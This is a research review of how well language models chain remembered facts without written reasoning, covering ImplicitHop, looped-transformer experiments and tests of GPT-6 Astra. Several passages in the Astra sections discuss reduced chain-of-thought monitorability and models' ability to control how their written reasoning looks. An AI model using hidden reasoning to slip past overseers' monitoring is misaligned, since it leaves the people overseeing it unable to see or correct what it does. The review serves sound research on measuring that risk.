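Detkov and colleagues call the three models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, which are product lines of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and the American chip maker NVIDIA, respectively. Their text gives no version numbers but mentions "Nemotron Ultra" once. This is probably Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA (2026) released on 4 June 2026. It has 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active at a time, and a setting that turns reasoning on or off.

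The Kimi version is harder to identify. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released on 16 July, has 2.8 trillion weights. The largest of the 12 other models in the study is the same size. If Kimi K3 is one of those 12, the Kimi with the headline scores must be a different version. There is no such clue for DeepSeek.

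Detkov and colleagues report results for the wider set of 15 models on a different task. The prompt lists the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, each with a two-letter label and about three neighbours on average. The model answers questions about the points exactly one, two or three steps from a starting point. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. The other 12 models, the smallest with 0.8 billion weights, followed the same pattern.

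A score at the bottom of that range is no better than guessing. In a network of this size, about eight points lie exactly two steps from a typical starting point, so a random guess would be right roughly one time in seven.

This can be consistent with the perfect two-hop scores on Wikidata chains in the prompt, because the network task requires more. Each Wikidata relation leads to exactly one entity, and the question specifies which relation to follow. In the network, each point has several unlabelled connections, and the model must also rule out points it could reach in one step. A model could learn to follow a single labelled path and still be unable to search a network in one pass.

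The network task uses no stored facts, so its results for 15 models don't show whether bigger or newer models combine more of the facts they have learned. The scores from memory come from three large models of roughly the same period. ImplicitHop therefore shows that the gap still exists in large open models in 2026, but provides little evidence of how fast it is closing.

### Which facts a model can use second

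The memory condition counts only chains whose facts the model can state, and the model combines the facts in 37% to 64% of them. Something other than knowing the facts must therefore separate these chains from the rest. Zhang and colleagues looked for the difference in models small enough to train from scratch, where they could control which facts the model had seen combined.

The dataset has 2,000 invented items and 200 invented relations, with 20 facts per item, or 40,000 facts in all. The models learned every fact individually. Training also included 273,600 two-hop questions built from 38,000 "practised" facts, about seven per fact. The other 2,000 "isolated" facts never appeared in a two-hop question during training. Each test question paired a practised or isolated first fact with a practised or isolated second fact, and none of these pairs had appeared in training.

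The table gives the share of test questions answered correctly by an ordinary eight-layer model and by looped models, which run their internal state through the same layers twice. The last column uses real facts from Wikidata.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model | Looped model, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% | 98% |
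| Practised | Isolated | About 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | About 0% | 84% | 66% |

The ordinary model learned to answer new two-hop questions only when the second fact was a practised one, and even that took very long training. It quickly memorised the two-hop questions in its training set, began to answer new pairs of practised facts much later, and learned to start from an isolated fact later still. Zhang and colleagues trained it for 3.5 million steps, which took 263 hours, and accuracy in the two rows with an isolated second fact stayed near zero throughout.

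### Why the second fact matters more

In this model, the bridge entity becomes readable by the fifth of the eight layers, at the word that completes the first fact. Layers six to eight then use it to find the answer. The lower layers do the whole lookup for a single fact, so the upper layers get no practice at looking up isolated facts. They do get practice at looking up practised facts, because the model has to retrieve these as the second step of questions during training.

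To check this, Zhang and colleagues stopped the last word of the question from drawing information from the word before it, in three layers at a time. Doing this in layers six to eight hardly affected answers about single facts but reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. When they did it in lower layers, the model lost much of its ability to answer about single facts but kept its two-hop answers. The two kinds of question depend on different layers, even when they ask for the same fact.

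An isolated fact can still work as the first step because the lower layers have learned it in the usual way. The upper layers then need to recognise the bridge entity whichever fact led to it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking the internal state for a bridge entity reached through one fact and inserting it into a question that had reached the same entity through another. Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model still answered correctly after the swap, first with states from practised facts and then with states from isolated ones. As each kind of swap began to work, accuracy on the matching test questions also rose.

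They then gave the upper layers the missing practice by training layers six to eight on the isolated facts after the main training. They presented these facts as internal states instead of words and included no two-hop questions. This took less than an hour and substantially improved both of the failing rows. In a cruder version, they fed the input vectors for single facts straight into the fifth layer. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% with a practised first fact and an isolated second one, but it reached only about 4% with two isolated facts and fell from over 80% to about 6% with an isolated first fact and a practised second one. The upper layers can clearly learn to look up isolated facts, but training these layers separately can damage what they already do.

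Looping avoids the separate training because the second pass uses the same weights that learned the facts in the first pass. It also makes the model represent the bridge entity in a similar way whether it retrieved the entity or read it in the question. Zhang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two internal states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They compared the retrieved bridge entity at layer five with the same entity as read at layer one, and found a similarity of about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. Balesni and colleagues had suggested that this kind of mismatch was why models could not combine two newly taught facts.

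The size of the looped model's gain is less certain than it looks in the table. The paper's main results give looped accuracy as 97% for an isolated first fact with a practised second one and 84% for two isolated facts, but an appendix gives about 80% and 60%. Looped models with more layers did better, so the choice of model could explain part of the difference. The results on real facts include only looped models, so they don't measure how much the loop helped there.

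Looping also gives the model more layers of processing, which may itself matter. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues found that the number of layers a model needs grows in proportion to the number of hops.

### From small models to large ones

A model trained on ordinary text probably gets much less practice at combining facts than these small models. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to answer new pairs of practised facts only when training contained more than about 5.4 two-hop questions per single fact. The facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a widely used question collection, support a ratio of only about 0.5. Researchers added links to those facts until the ratio reached 6.25, and models then combined practised facts in new ways, but not facts they had seen only in isolation. Zhang and colleagues ran their own test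 on real facts at a ratio of 7.2, using the 100 best-connected people in a Wikidata collection and everything linked to them.

The explanation still predicts that, in large models, a fact that often appears in text as the second of two steps should combine with almost any first fact, while one that appears only by itself should nearly always fail as the second step. Web text surely contains both kinds of fact, which would produce partial success like that in ImplicitHop.

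*How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, an earlier study that also trained models from scratch on invented facts, supports the main finding. A model's success on the second hop depended on whether particular combinations appeared in its training questions. Learning the single facts separately sped up training but wasn't necessary. Both studies used small models and artificial data, so neither shows that the same cause operates in DeepSeek or Kimi.

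### A dispute about the order of the steps

Zhang and colleagues' account assumes that a model finds the bridge entity first and the answer in later layers. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that this holds for trained language models in general. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE and sorted the questions by what each model got right. The counts for the two-hop questions follow.

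| | GPT-J, 6B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts known, two-hop answer right | 233 | 609 |
| Both facts known, two-hop answer wrong | 298 | 420 |
| Compositionality gap | 56% | 41% |
| Two-hop answer and at least one fact wrong | 562 | 301 |

Llama 3 8B came out about three years after GPT-J and is only slightly larger, yet its gap is 15 points smaller. This is one of the few cases where two generations of similar size were tested on questions from the same source under the same rule. But the one-hop filter left 531 questions for GPT-J and 1,029 for Llama, and MQuAKE does not screen for shortcuts. Llama 3 8B's 59% is also close to the best score from memory in ImplicitHop, achieved by a model many times larger, which suggests that MQuAKE's questions are easier.

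Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes, the technique that the SOCRATES team had applied to Mistral 7B, to find out when each entity appears inside the model. They put the model's internal state at every layer into words, both at the end of the name in the question and at the question's last word, and noted the earliest layer at which each entity appeared in those words.

On two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's averages follow the usual order, with the bridge entity before the answer. The bridge entity appeared at about layer 5 at the end of the name, and the answer at about layer 10 at the last word. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared at about layer 4, before the first bridge entity, which appeared at about layer 6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. However, when the first bridge entity at the name is compared with the answer at the last word, only Llama's four-hop averages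 are inverted, and GPT-J's are not inverted at any length.

Individual questions also vary a lot around the averages. Liu and colleagues write that two-hop questions show no inversion, but when they counted individual questions, the answer appeared before the bridge entity in 37% of the 258 two-hop questions where both could be read. In those cases, the model had something like the answer before the entity that should have led to it was readable.

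### What an early answer means

Liu and colleagues attribute the early answers to what they call horizontal recall, something like intuition, in which the wording of the question prompts likely answers without the intermediate steps. A question that ends by asking for the official language of a country might make "English" readable before the model has worked out which country it is. Disturbing the early layers at the last few words of the question hurt GPT-J's answers more than disturbing them at the name. For Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, the last words mattered much less than the name, so it relied less on horizontal recall than GPT-J did.

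Early answers could also come from guessing or memorisation. Many answers in MQuAKE are the sort a model can guess, and Liu and colleagues ran no deletion test. Early layers also produce noisy text in this test, and common countries and cities appear in it by chance. Llama's four-hop inversion remained after Liu and colleagues filtered for this.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their small model. While it was still memorising its training questions, the answer became readable before the bridge entity had clearly formed. The bridge entity came first, as expected, only after the model had learned to handle new pairs. An early answer is therefore compatible with their account if the model has memorised or guessed it. On that reading, Liu and colleagues' 37% roughly indicates how many right answers on MQuAKE bypass the bridge entity, and it doesn't undermine the explanation for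 why the route through it fails. But it makes that explanation harder to check in a large model, where some right answers come from combining facts and others from shortcuts.

The two groups also disagree about failures. Liu and colleagues examined questions that a model got wrong although it could state each fact in reply to a short question. They found that the later entities were harder to read in the early layers than on questions the model got right, and that in the deep layers the answer often did not become more prominent than the bridge entities. They conclude that a model may fail to recall such a fact within a longer question, and that its upper layers may then fail to extract the answer. This describes the failures more than it explains them, since the right answer would be only weakly detectable when a model errs under almost any explanation.

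The same ambiguity affects an experiment by Biran and colleagues, who repaired failed questions by moving a late internal state into an earlier layer. If models work hop by hop, the move leaves more layers for looking up the second fact. Liu and colleagues argue that it instead strengthens the early recall of the answer. Zhang and colleagues' results favour the first explanation, because practice at retrieving the second fact in the upper layers was enough to repair many failures in their models. However, their setup contains no familiar wording that could prompt a guess.

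Rewording the questions could distinguish the two accounts in a real model. If failures depend on how the question prompts the model to recall each fact, a different phrasing should often let the model answer a pair it had failed. MQuAKE has three phrasings of every question, which could be used for this test. If failures instead depend on how the second fact appeared in training, the same pairs should fail under every phrasing, and they should be the pairs whose second fact rarely follows another in the training text. Researchers could check this last prediction with OLMo, whose training text is public.

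## GPT-6 Astra and the models just before it, September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its weights and training text are private, so outsiders can study it only by asking it questions. That month, Rohan Subramani compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a post on the forum LessWrong. When told to answer immediately, Astra completed chains of facts that Sol almost never got right. Subramani estimates that when at least one fact is somewhat rare, Astra can chain roughly four or five steps and Sol two or three.

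An index of no-reasoning ability from the same month also covers chains of real facts, but none of the figures here come from it.

### From Belgrade back to Einstein

Belgrade's international airport is named after an inventor. In one of Subramani's questions, the model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The question has three steps, one each to find the inventor, the number and the element. Three longer versions each replace one more name with a description. Belgrade becomes the national capital farthest down the Danube, then the Danube becomes the longest river through Ulm, and then Ulm becomes the city where Albert Einstein was born.

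In another pair of questions, the answer is a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as a certain grain. The short version describes the grain as the one used to brew sake. The long version identifies a country by its flag and the grain by that country's national drink. Subramani left all the answers out of the post so that future models wouldn't learn them from it.

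| Question | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist, starting from sake | 3 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Physicist, starting from a flag | 5 | 100% | 5% | 20 |
| Element, starting from Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| Element, starting from the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Element, starting from Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Element, starting from Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

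On the element questions, Astra does worse as the chain gets longer, though not by an even amount each time. With 50 samples, each score has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the difference between the Danube and Ulm versions could easily be noise. The drop from 62% to 20% is too large for that. The fact added at that point, Einstein's birthplace, is surely better known than the name of Belgrade's airport, so the added length probably did the damage. (Einstein's name could also have misled the model, since there is an element called einsteinium. The wrong answers would show whether it did.)

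The number of steps doesn't set a fixed limit on what Astra can answer, because it got the five-step physicist question right every time. That question may be easier than it looks, though, since the flag, the drink and the grain are closely associated in ordinary text and a model might reach the grain without first identifying the country. Subramani accepts that Astra may skip steps on some of his questions, but he thinks this unlikely for most of them.

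### How much 24 questions can show

Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on both models, for a total of 540 samples per model. He presents the test as a way to build intuition and suggests that someone else add error bars and more models. Error bars on the percentages above would cover only part of the uncertainty. Asking the Ulm question 50 times measures how consistently a model answers that question, not how well it would answer other five-step questions. Four of the six questions in the table are also versions of a single chain, so a model that knew one fact in it especially well would do better on all four.

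The table also exaggerates the typical difference between the models, because Subramani picked these examples as instructive and Sol does badly on all of them. On the full set, Astra scored at least as high as Sol on every prompt, but Subramani gives no average. His charts sort the prompts by number of hops, and he warns that these counts may be one too low.

There was no one-hop filter, so Sol's failures might come from a fact it recalls unreliably. It got the Belgrade question right six times out of 20, so it can sometimes produce the inventor. The failures might also come from spelling, because every question in the table requires the model to count or compare letters, which is awkward for a system that reads text as tokens. The sake question needs only one simple fact before the spelling step, and Sol's score of zero there could mean that it can't combine facts or that it can't work with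 the letters of a word it hasn't written down. Testing the same chain without the spelling step would distinguish these two explanations.

Guessing is a smaller problem. Most inventors' surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that named any element with an atomic number in that range would have about a one-in-six chance of being right. Astra's 20% on the longest version is close to that, so it is weak evidence of a six-step chain. Guessing can't explain 62% or 70%, unless Astra tended to name this particular element. Checking for that with the shuffled-answer baseline that Balesni and colleagues used would require many more questions of the same kind.

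For these reasons, the test is weak evidence about two-hop questions in the narrow sense. None of the published examples simply links two facts, such as who performed a song and who his wife is. But the result is evidence that something changed between Sol and Astra, because both models got identical questions and instructions, and differences such as 70% against 0%, with 50 samples each, are far too large to be chance.

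### Whether Astra answered at once

Subramani told both models not to reason and to "emit the final answer on your very first token", and then asked for a single word. He checked that the responses contained no reasoning and that OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample.

Outsiders can't turn off Astra's reasoning. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the model internally with reasoning set to none but has no current plans to offer this setting to users. Subramani therefore had to rely on Astra to follow his instructions and on OpenAI to count the tokens correctly.

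The pattern of errors supports the count. Subramani estimates that a person who knew all the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. A model that secretly wrote out its steps should have little trouble with them, but Astra failed the Einstein version four times out of five. Both models also scored 0% on a cipher they had to decode from one worked example, where hidden reasoning would presumably have produced some successes.

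### Thirty minutes of mathematics

In OpenAI's own tests, too, Astra could do more without reasoning. The OpenAI card says the range of such tasks is much wider than for earlier models and includes tasks that demand an immediate number, where the model can't move its reasoning into the answer or into a call to another program. OpenAI gives no scores for these tests and doesn't mention factual two-hop questions. It considers the change a loss for monitoring, and acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day as the card, that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

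The result that drew the most attention came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and appeared in OpenAI's system card. The institute gave the models competition mathematics problems and allowed no chain of thought. It then estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, 8.6 times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes, or about three doublings in one generation.

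The institute had little time for testing, and it cautioned that the estimate may be inflated because Astra may have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training. Oddly, Astra solves half of the mathematics problems that take a person 30 minutes but fails factual questions that take two minutes. Subramani thinks multi-hop questions are especially hard to answer without writing. A trained model may also recognise a shortcut in a mathematics problem, but it usually has to follow a chain of unrelated facts one fact at a time.

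### A second estimate and its invented benchmarks

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) tested Astra on 37 benchmarks from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*. The benchmarks cover much more than mathematics, and most require a single-token answer. The reported number of hidden reasoning tokens was zero on about 71,000 samples.

The usual calculation was unreliable for Astra because it needs tasks that a model starts to fail as they get longer, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks. The curve fitted to the original 31 single-token benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a range that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. That reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead dropped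 the benchmarks that Astra had mastered, they got 9 minutes. They settled on 15 to 40 minutes as the likely range.

A commenter objected that the data didn't justify the imaginary zeros, since Astra might well get half of some two-hour tasks right. He thought success didn't fall smoothly enough with task length for Astra to have a well-defined horizon, and that the data could show at most that it was above 8 minutes. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some short puzzles and that a horizon of many hours was implausible, but agreed that they needed longer tasks. The commenter seems right that the upper end is mostly assumption.

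The estimate depends less on the imaginary benchmarks at a higher standard of reliability. The horizon at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time is about one minute without them and a minute and a half with them. Astra's ability varies widely by task. On the 16 benchmarks that allow a separate estimate, the horizon ranges from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for judging an AI agent's actions, with a median of around two or three minutes. These figures are easier to reconcile with Subramani's results than the headline estimate of half an hour.

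Astra got all 1,000 questions right on an "N-hop lookup" task, one of the ten mastered benchmarks, including chains of ten links. The name suggests that the model looks up the links in the prompt instead of recalling them. That would fit ImplicitHop, where models followed supplied facts much better than remembered ones. If the links are in the prompt, Astra can follow ten of them there, but it begins to fail at four when it has to recall them.

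### What OpenAI has said about the architecture

About two days before the release, the technology news outlet The Information, citing inside sources, reported that Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied this. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who explained the design in an article soon after the release, thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping but stresses that the report is unverified.

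In a statement that Raschka reproduces, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the coverage by saying that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another before the model produces a token. Looping a stack of layers twice doubles it, and so does using twice as many ordinary layers. Pachocki's statement therefore allows either design, as Raschka points out, and also a model no deeper than GPT-4. It doesn't give a number of layers, because OpenAI has never published one for GPT-4.

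Pachocki also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI makes a narrower claim in the system card, where it is quite confident that architecture changes didn't cause the rise in controllability, its term for a model's ability to follow instructions about how its written reasoning should look. OpenAI found that controllability rose together with the ability to answer without reasoning. This correlation doesn't show that the rise in no-reasoning ability was also independent of architecture changes, and OpenAI doesn't claim in the card that it does.

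### How a looped transformer works

Raschka explains looping with the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B. It applies its 22 layers twice, so a token passes through 44 layers but the model stores weights for only 22. Its developers found that a third pass brought small gains but made training slower and less stable. ByteDance's Ouro runs a stack of 48 layers four times, for 192 in all. The idea goes back at least to the 2018 Universal Transformer, which could also learn how many passes each token needed.

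Looping saves memory but little computation, since two passes through 22 layers take about as much computation as one pass through 44. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, that compared looped and ordinary models with the same number of weights and about the same computation per token. By its estimate, the looped models needed 7% to 18% less training computation to reach the same quality of prediction. That saving is useful, but it is unlikely to raise a score from 0% to 70%.

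Chained facts might gain more from looping than ordinary text does. Subramani suggests that a second pass gives a model another chance to retrieve facts that it stores in early layers. A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a model stores each fact in just one layer, that the layers are random, and that it can use a fact only when the pass reaches that layer. For a chain of $k$ facts, one pass works only if the facts happen to lie in the right order, which is one of $k!$ equally likely orders. With two passes, the model can collect the early links on one pass and the rest on the next, so the sequence of layers may go backwards once. There are $2^k$ ways to divide the $k$ layers between the passes, but $k+1$ of these produce the same fully ascending order, so the number of workable orders is $2^k - k$:

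$$P_{\text{one pass}} = \frac{1}{k!} \qquad P_{\text{two passes}} = \frac{2^k - k}{k!}$$

| Facts in the chain | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 23% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 8% |

Under these assumptions, doubling the number of layers does not help an ordinary model chain facts, because the chance that its facts lie in the right order is still one in $k!$. A looped model and an ordinary one of the same depth can differ greatly in how many facts they can chain, so Pachocki's factor of two does not rule out a large effect from looping.

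In this calculation, the chain length that succeeds half the time rises from two to four, close to Subramani's impression of Sol and Astra. The match is only weak evidence for the calculation, because real models probably store many facts in more than one layer, and Balesni and colleagues found that placing facts in the right order of layers didn't repair their model's failures. The calculation also predicts that a model will either always or never complete a given chain, which seems inconsistent with Astra's 62% on the Ulm question.

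### Looped and ordinary models of equal depth

Experiments on small models agree with the calculation. Zhang and colleagues found that looping let their model use facts it had learned only in isolation as the second step of a question. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared a four-layer model that ran its layers twice with an ordinary eight-layer model, so both had the same depth and did about the same amount of computation. The test questions combined facts that the models had never seen in any combination. The ordinary model scored zero however long it was trained, while the looped model scored above zero.

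The ordinary model failed at the second lookup, as Zhang and colleagues also found. The two studies constructed their data using the same method, so they aren't fully independent.

In Kohli and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the new combinations levelled off after about 2,000 rounds through the training data with four passes, compared with about 7,000 with two. In separate tests on longer chains, raising the number of passes after training let models handle more hops than they had trained on. Too many passes made the answers worse, which the researchers call overthinking.

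These results may not carry over to Astra. The models learned a few hundred thousand invented facts and questions, and they could combine unfamiliar facts only after thousands of passes through the training set, long after they had memorised it. A commercial model is probably trained on most of its text far fewer times. Nobody has shown that looping has the same effect at commercial scale, on facts learned from ordinary writing.

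### Looping, training or contamination

Subramani first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems, because he couldn't see how it could do half an hour's mathematics without writing if it was at most twice as deep as GPT-4. He changed his mind when Astra did far better than Sol on his own questions, many of which he had just made up. No document is likely to connect Ulm, an airport and an element. That argument doesn't apply to the institute's mathematics problems, so the 30.9 minutes could still be inflated.

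He now leans towards looping as a hypothesis. A loop gives the model a second chance to retrieve facts, and he points out that it also passes the whole internal state back to the early layers, whereas a model that writes out its steps passes back one token at a time. He understands OpenAI's explanation to be that Astra is simply more intelligent, which he finds unsatisfying because it doesn't include a mechanism. He argues that something specific must let the model retrieve more facts in sequence, and that intelligence doesn't require this ability, since a clever model could do the same reasoning in writing.

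Raschka credits most of Astra's strength to better training recipes and data. He thinks looping helps a little, and in a shorter note on the press reports he calls it a tiny architectural tweak. But he is explaining why Astra is good in general, and his evidence, such as the saving in training computation, concerns average performance. A change that barely affects average performance could still help a great deal with chained facts. He also discusses a 2025 study in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of stored information almost unchanged. If the same holds for facts, a looped model should store no more single facts than an ordinary model with the same number of weights, but it should combine more of them. Subramani's test can't show whether this is true of Astra, because he didn't ask about the single facts separately.

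Better training could supply the mechanism that Subramani asks for. The small models of Zhang and colleagues could use a fact as a second step once they had practised it in that role. A developer could give a model this practice by adding many chained questions to its training data, without changing the model's design, and might describe the change only as improved data. The system card contains a hint that training had an effect. OpenAI found that Astra's controllability rose more than that of previous models during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good answers. The architecture stays the same throughout that stage. If the ability to answer without reasoning rose at the same time, looping can't be the whole cause, although it might still be what made the training so effective.

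More than one of these explanations could be true, and only OpenAI has the models needed to separate their effects properly. It could train an ordinary model of Astra's depth on the same data and compare the two on Subramani's questions. Outsiders could run a smaller test with Nanbeige4.2-3B or Ouro, whose weights are public. They could give the looped model and an ordinary model of similar size the same two-hop questions, keep only those whose single facts both models know, and see whether the looped model answers more of them correctly.

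## Which results can be compared, and how they match progress elsewhere

Researchers have mostly designed each two-hop test for the models of its own year, so anyone looking for a trend has to compare results that differ in several ways at once. The simplest test of progress would ask every generation of models the same questions under the same rules.

*Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought*, a September 2026 post, tests models on 19 kinds of task without written reasoning. One kind requires chaining remembered facts, all of which models near the frontier could state individually. The post estimates the length of chain that each model completes half the time: 3.6 facts for Astra and 2.8 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

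### The experiments side by side

| Study | Date | Models | Source of the facts | One-hop filter | Control on reasoning | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 2022 | code-davinci-002 | HotpotQA | None | Answer-only examples | Raw accuracy |
| Zhong and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-J, Vicuna-7B | Wikidata | Facts GPT-J knows | Direct answers | Accuracy over three phrasings |
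| *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* | Feb 2024 | LLaMA-2, 7B to 70B | Wikidata | None | No answers scored | Internal recall of the bridge and its use |
| Yang and colleagues | Nov 2024 | 41, including GPT-4o | Wikidata, screened for shortcuts | Per model | Fill in the blank; answers that name the bridge first don't count | Share of known pairs combined |
| Balesni and colleagues, real facts | 2024–25 | 18, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 | Biran and colleagues' questions | Per model | Told to give a noun phrase only | Accuracy with and without written steps |
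| Balesni and colleagues, invented facts | 2024–25 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Invented | Facts taught until known | Told to answer directly | Accuracy and loss |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick | Oct 2025 | Llama 3, OLMo 2, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | Mainly Wikidata and IMDb; half the pooled tasks aren't factual | Per model | Ten answer-only examples | Compositionality gap |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-J, Llama 3 8B | MQuAKE | Per model | Neither model has hidden reasoning | Counts of right and wrong answers |
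| Test of Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Written by hand | None | Told to answer at once; zero reasoning tokens | Accuracy on 24 prompts |
| *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* | Sept 2026 | Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and others | Facts that near-frontier models know | Applied once, for all models | Answer-only examples; reasoning tokens checked | Chain length at 50% success |
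| Detkov and colleagues | Oct 2026 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron | Wikidata | Per model | Reasoning switched off | Share of known chains combined |

A fair comparison between studies requires the same questions, one-hop filter, prompt and control on reasoning. The next table shows which of these match for the pairs of studies that come closest to a fair comparison, usually because they share a model. "Partly" means that both studies filter questions separately for each model, but only one also removes questions that the model could guess.

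| Pair | Shared model | Same questions | Same filter | Same prompt | Both keep out written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang; Khandelwal and Pavlick | GPT-4o | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Yang; Balesni, real facts | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhong; Liu | GPT-J | Same source | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Balesni, invented facts; Liu | Llama 3 8B | No | No | No | Yes |
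| Yang; Detkov | None known | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick; Detkov | Perhaps DeepSeek | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The two Astra tests | GPT-6 Astra | No | No | No | Yes |

None of these pairs meets all four conditions. Even when two studies both use a one-hop filter, a fact may count as known in one but not in the other. For MQuAKE, Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact after seeing eight solved examples. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-J for the single facts in MQuAKE, it missed at least one in more than half of the two-hop questions. Since the model was the same, the difference probably comes from how the two groups asked.

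### One model, several scores

Three of the experiments tested GPT-4o. It combined 7.6% of the pairs of facts it knew in SOCRATES and 51% in Khandelwal and Pavlick's mixture of tasks. It scored at chance when combining invented facts that Balesni and colleagues had taught it.

The choice of bridge entity alone could produce a difference as large as the one between 7.6% and 51%. In SOCRATES, GPT-4o combined 84.5% of the pairs linked by a country and 5.7% of those linked by a year. If a share $s$ of the questions in a test went through a country and the rest through a year, its score would be

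$$\text{score} = 0.845\,s + 0.057\,(1 - s)$$

This reaches 51% when $s$ is about 0.57. The calculation is only an illustration, because Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions include arithmetic and translation, and their questions about books have the author as the intermediate step. But it shows that changing the questions can raise the same model's score nearly sevenfold.

GPT-4o also refers to more than one model. Balesni and colleagues used the May 2024 version for real facts and the August 2024 version for invented ones.

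Llama 3 8B's scores vary just as widely. It combined 59% of the fact pairs it could recall on MQuAKE, while its chat version combined none when both facts were invented. With one invented fact and one familiar one, the chat version answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly. It recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time but the familiar one only about 65%. If the 20% is a share of all questions, the chat version combined at most about 31% of the pairs it could recall (0.20 / 0.65).

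In preliminary runs, Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain the difference between 0% and 20%.

Astra's two results are closer together. Its chain length at 50% success was 3.6 facts in the 19-task test, and its limit was estimated at roughly four or five steps in the comparison with Sol. Some of those steps involved counting letters rather than recalling facts, so the two results may be closer than they appear.

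### Gains measured within one study

The least confounded gain is between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues tested both models on questions whose single facts both knew, and the larger model combined the facts correctly on 6.7 percentage points more of them. More knowledge, easier bridge entities or a better prompt can't explain the difference. The larger model either combined facts better or had learned more shortcuts that the study's filters missed. But OpenAI released the two models within a few months of each other, so this is a gain from size within one generation.

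Khandelwal and Pavlick's Llama 3 series shows a larger rise that is harder to interpret. The model with 1 billion weights combined 28% of the fact pairs it knew, and the one with 405 billion combined 61%. The one-hop filter removes unknown facts but leaves each model with a different set of questions, which could hide some of the gain. The vague prompt doesn't seem to cause the rise, because the gap shrank faster with size when the prompt described the task. Direct associations between a book and a year could still account for part of the rise.

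Liu and colleagues' counts for GPT-J, from 2021, and Llama 3 8B, from 2024, allow a rough split between knowing more and combining more. The number of two-hop questions that a model got right while knowing both facts rose from 233 to 609. Over the same period, the number of questions with both facts known rose from 531 to 1,029, and the share of those that the model combined rose from 44% to 59%:

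$$\frac{609}{233} = \frac{1029}{531} \times \frac{0.592}{0.439} \approx 1.94 \times 1.35 \approx 2.6$$

On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the gain came from recalling more facts and one third from combining them more often. This assumes that both models answered the same questions. The share credited to combining facts may be too large, since MQuAKE doesn't screen for shortcuts and Llama 3 8B was probably trained on more pages that mention both ends of a chain.

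Sol and Astra answered the same questions under the same instructions, so Astra's lead on that test isn't due to easier bridges or a different prompt. Some of the lead might come from Astra knowing more of the facts, because the test didn't filter out questions whose individual facts a model didn't know. The 19-task test is less affected by this problem because its author chose facts that strong models already know.

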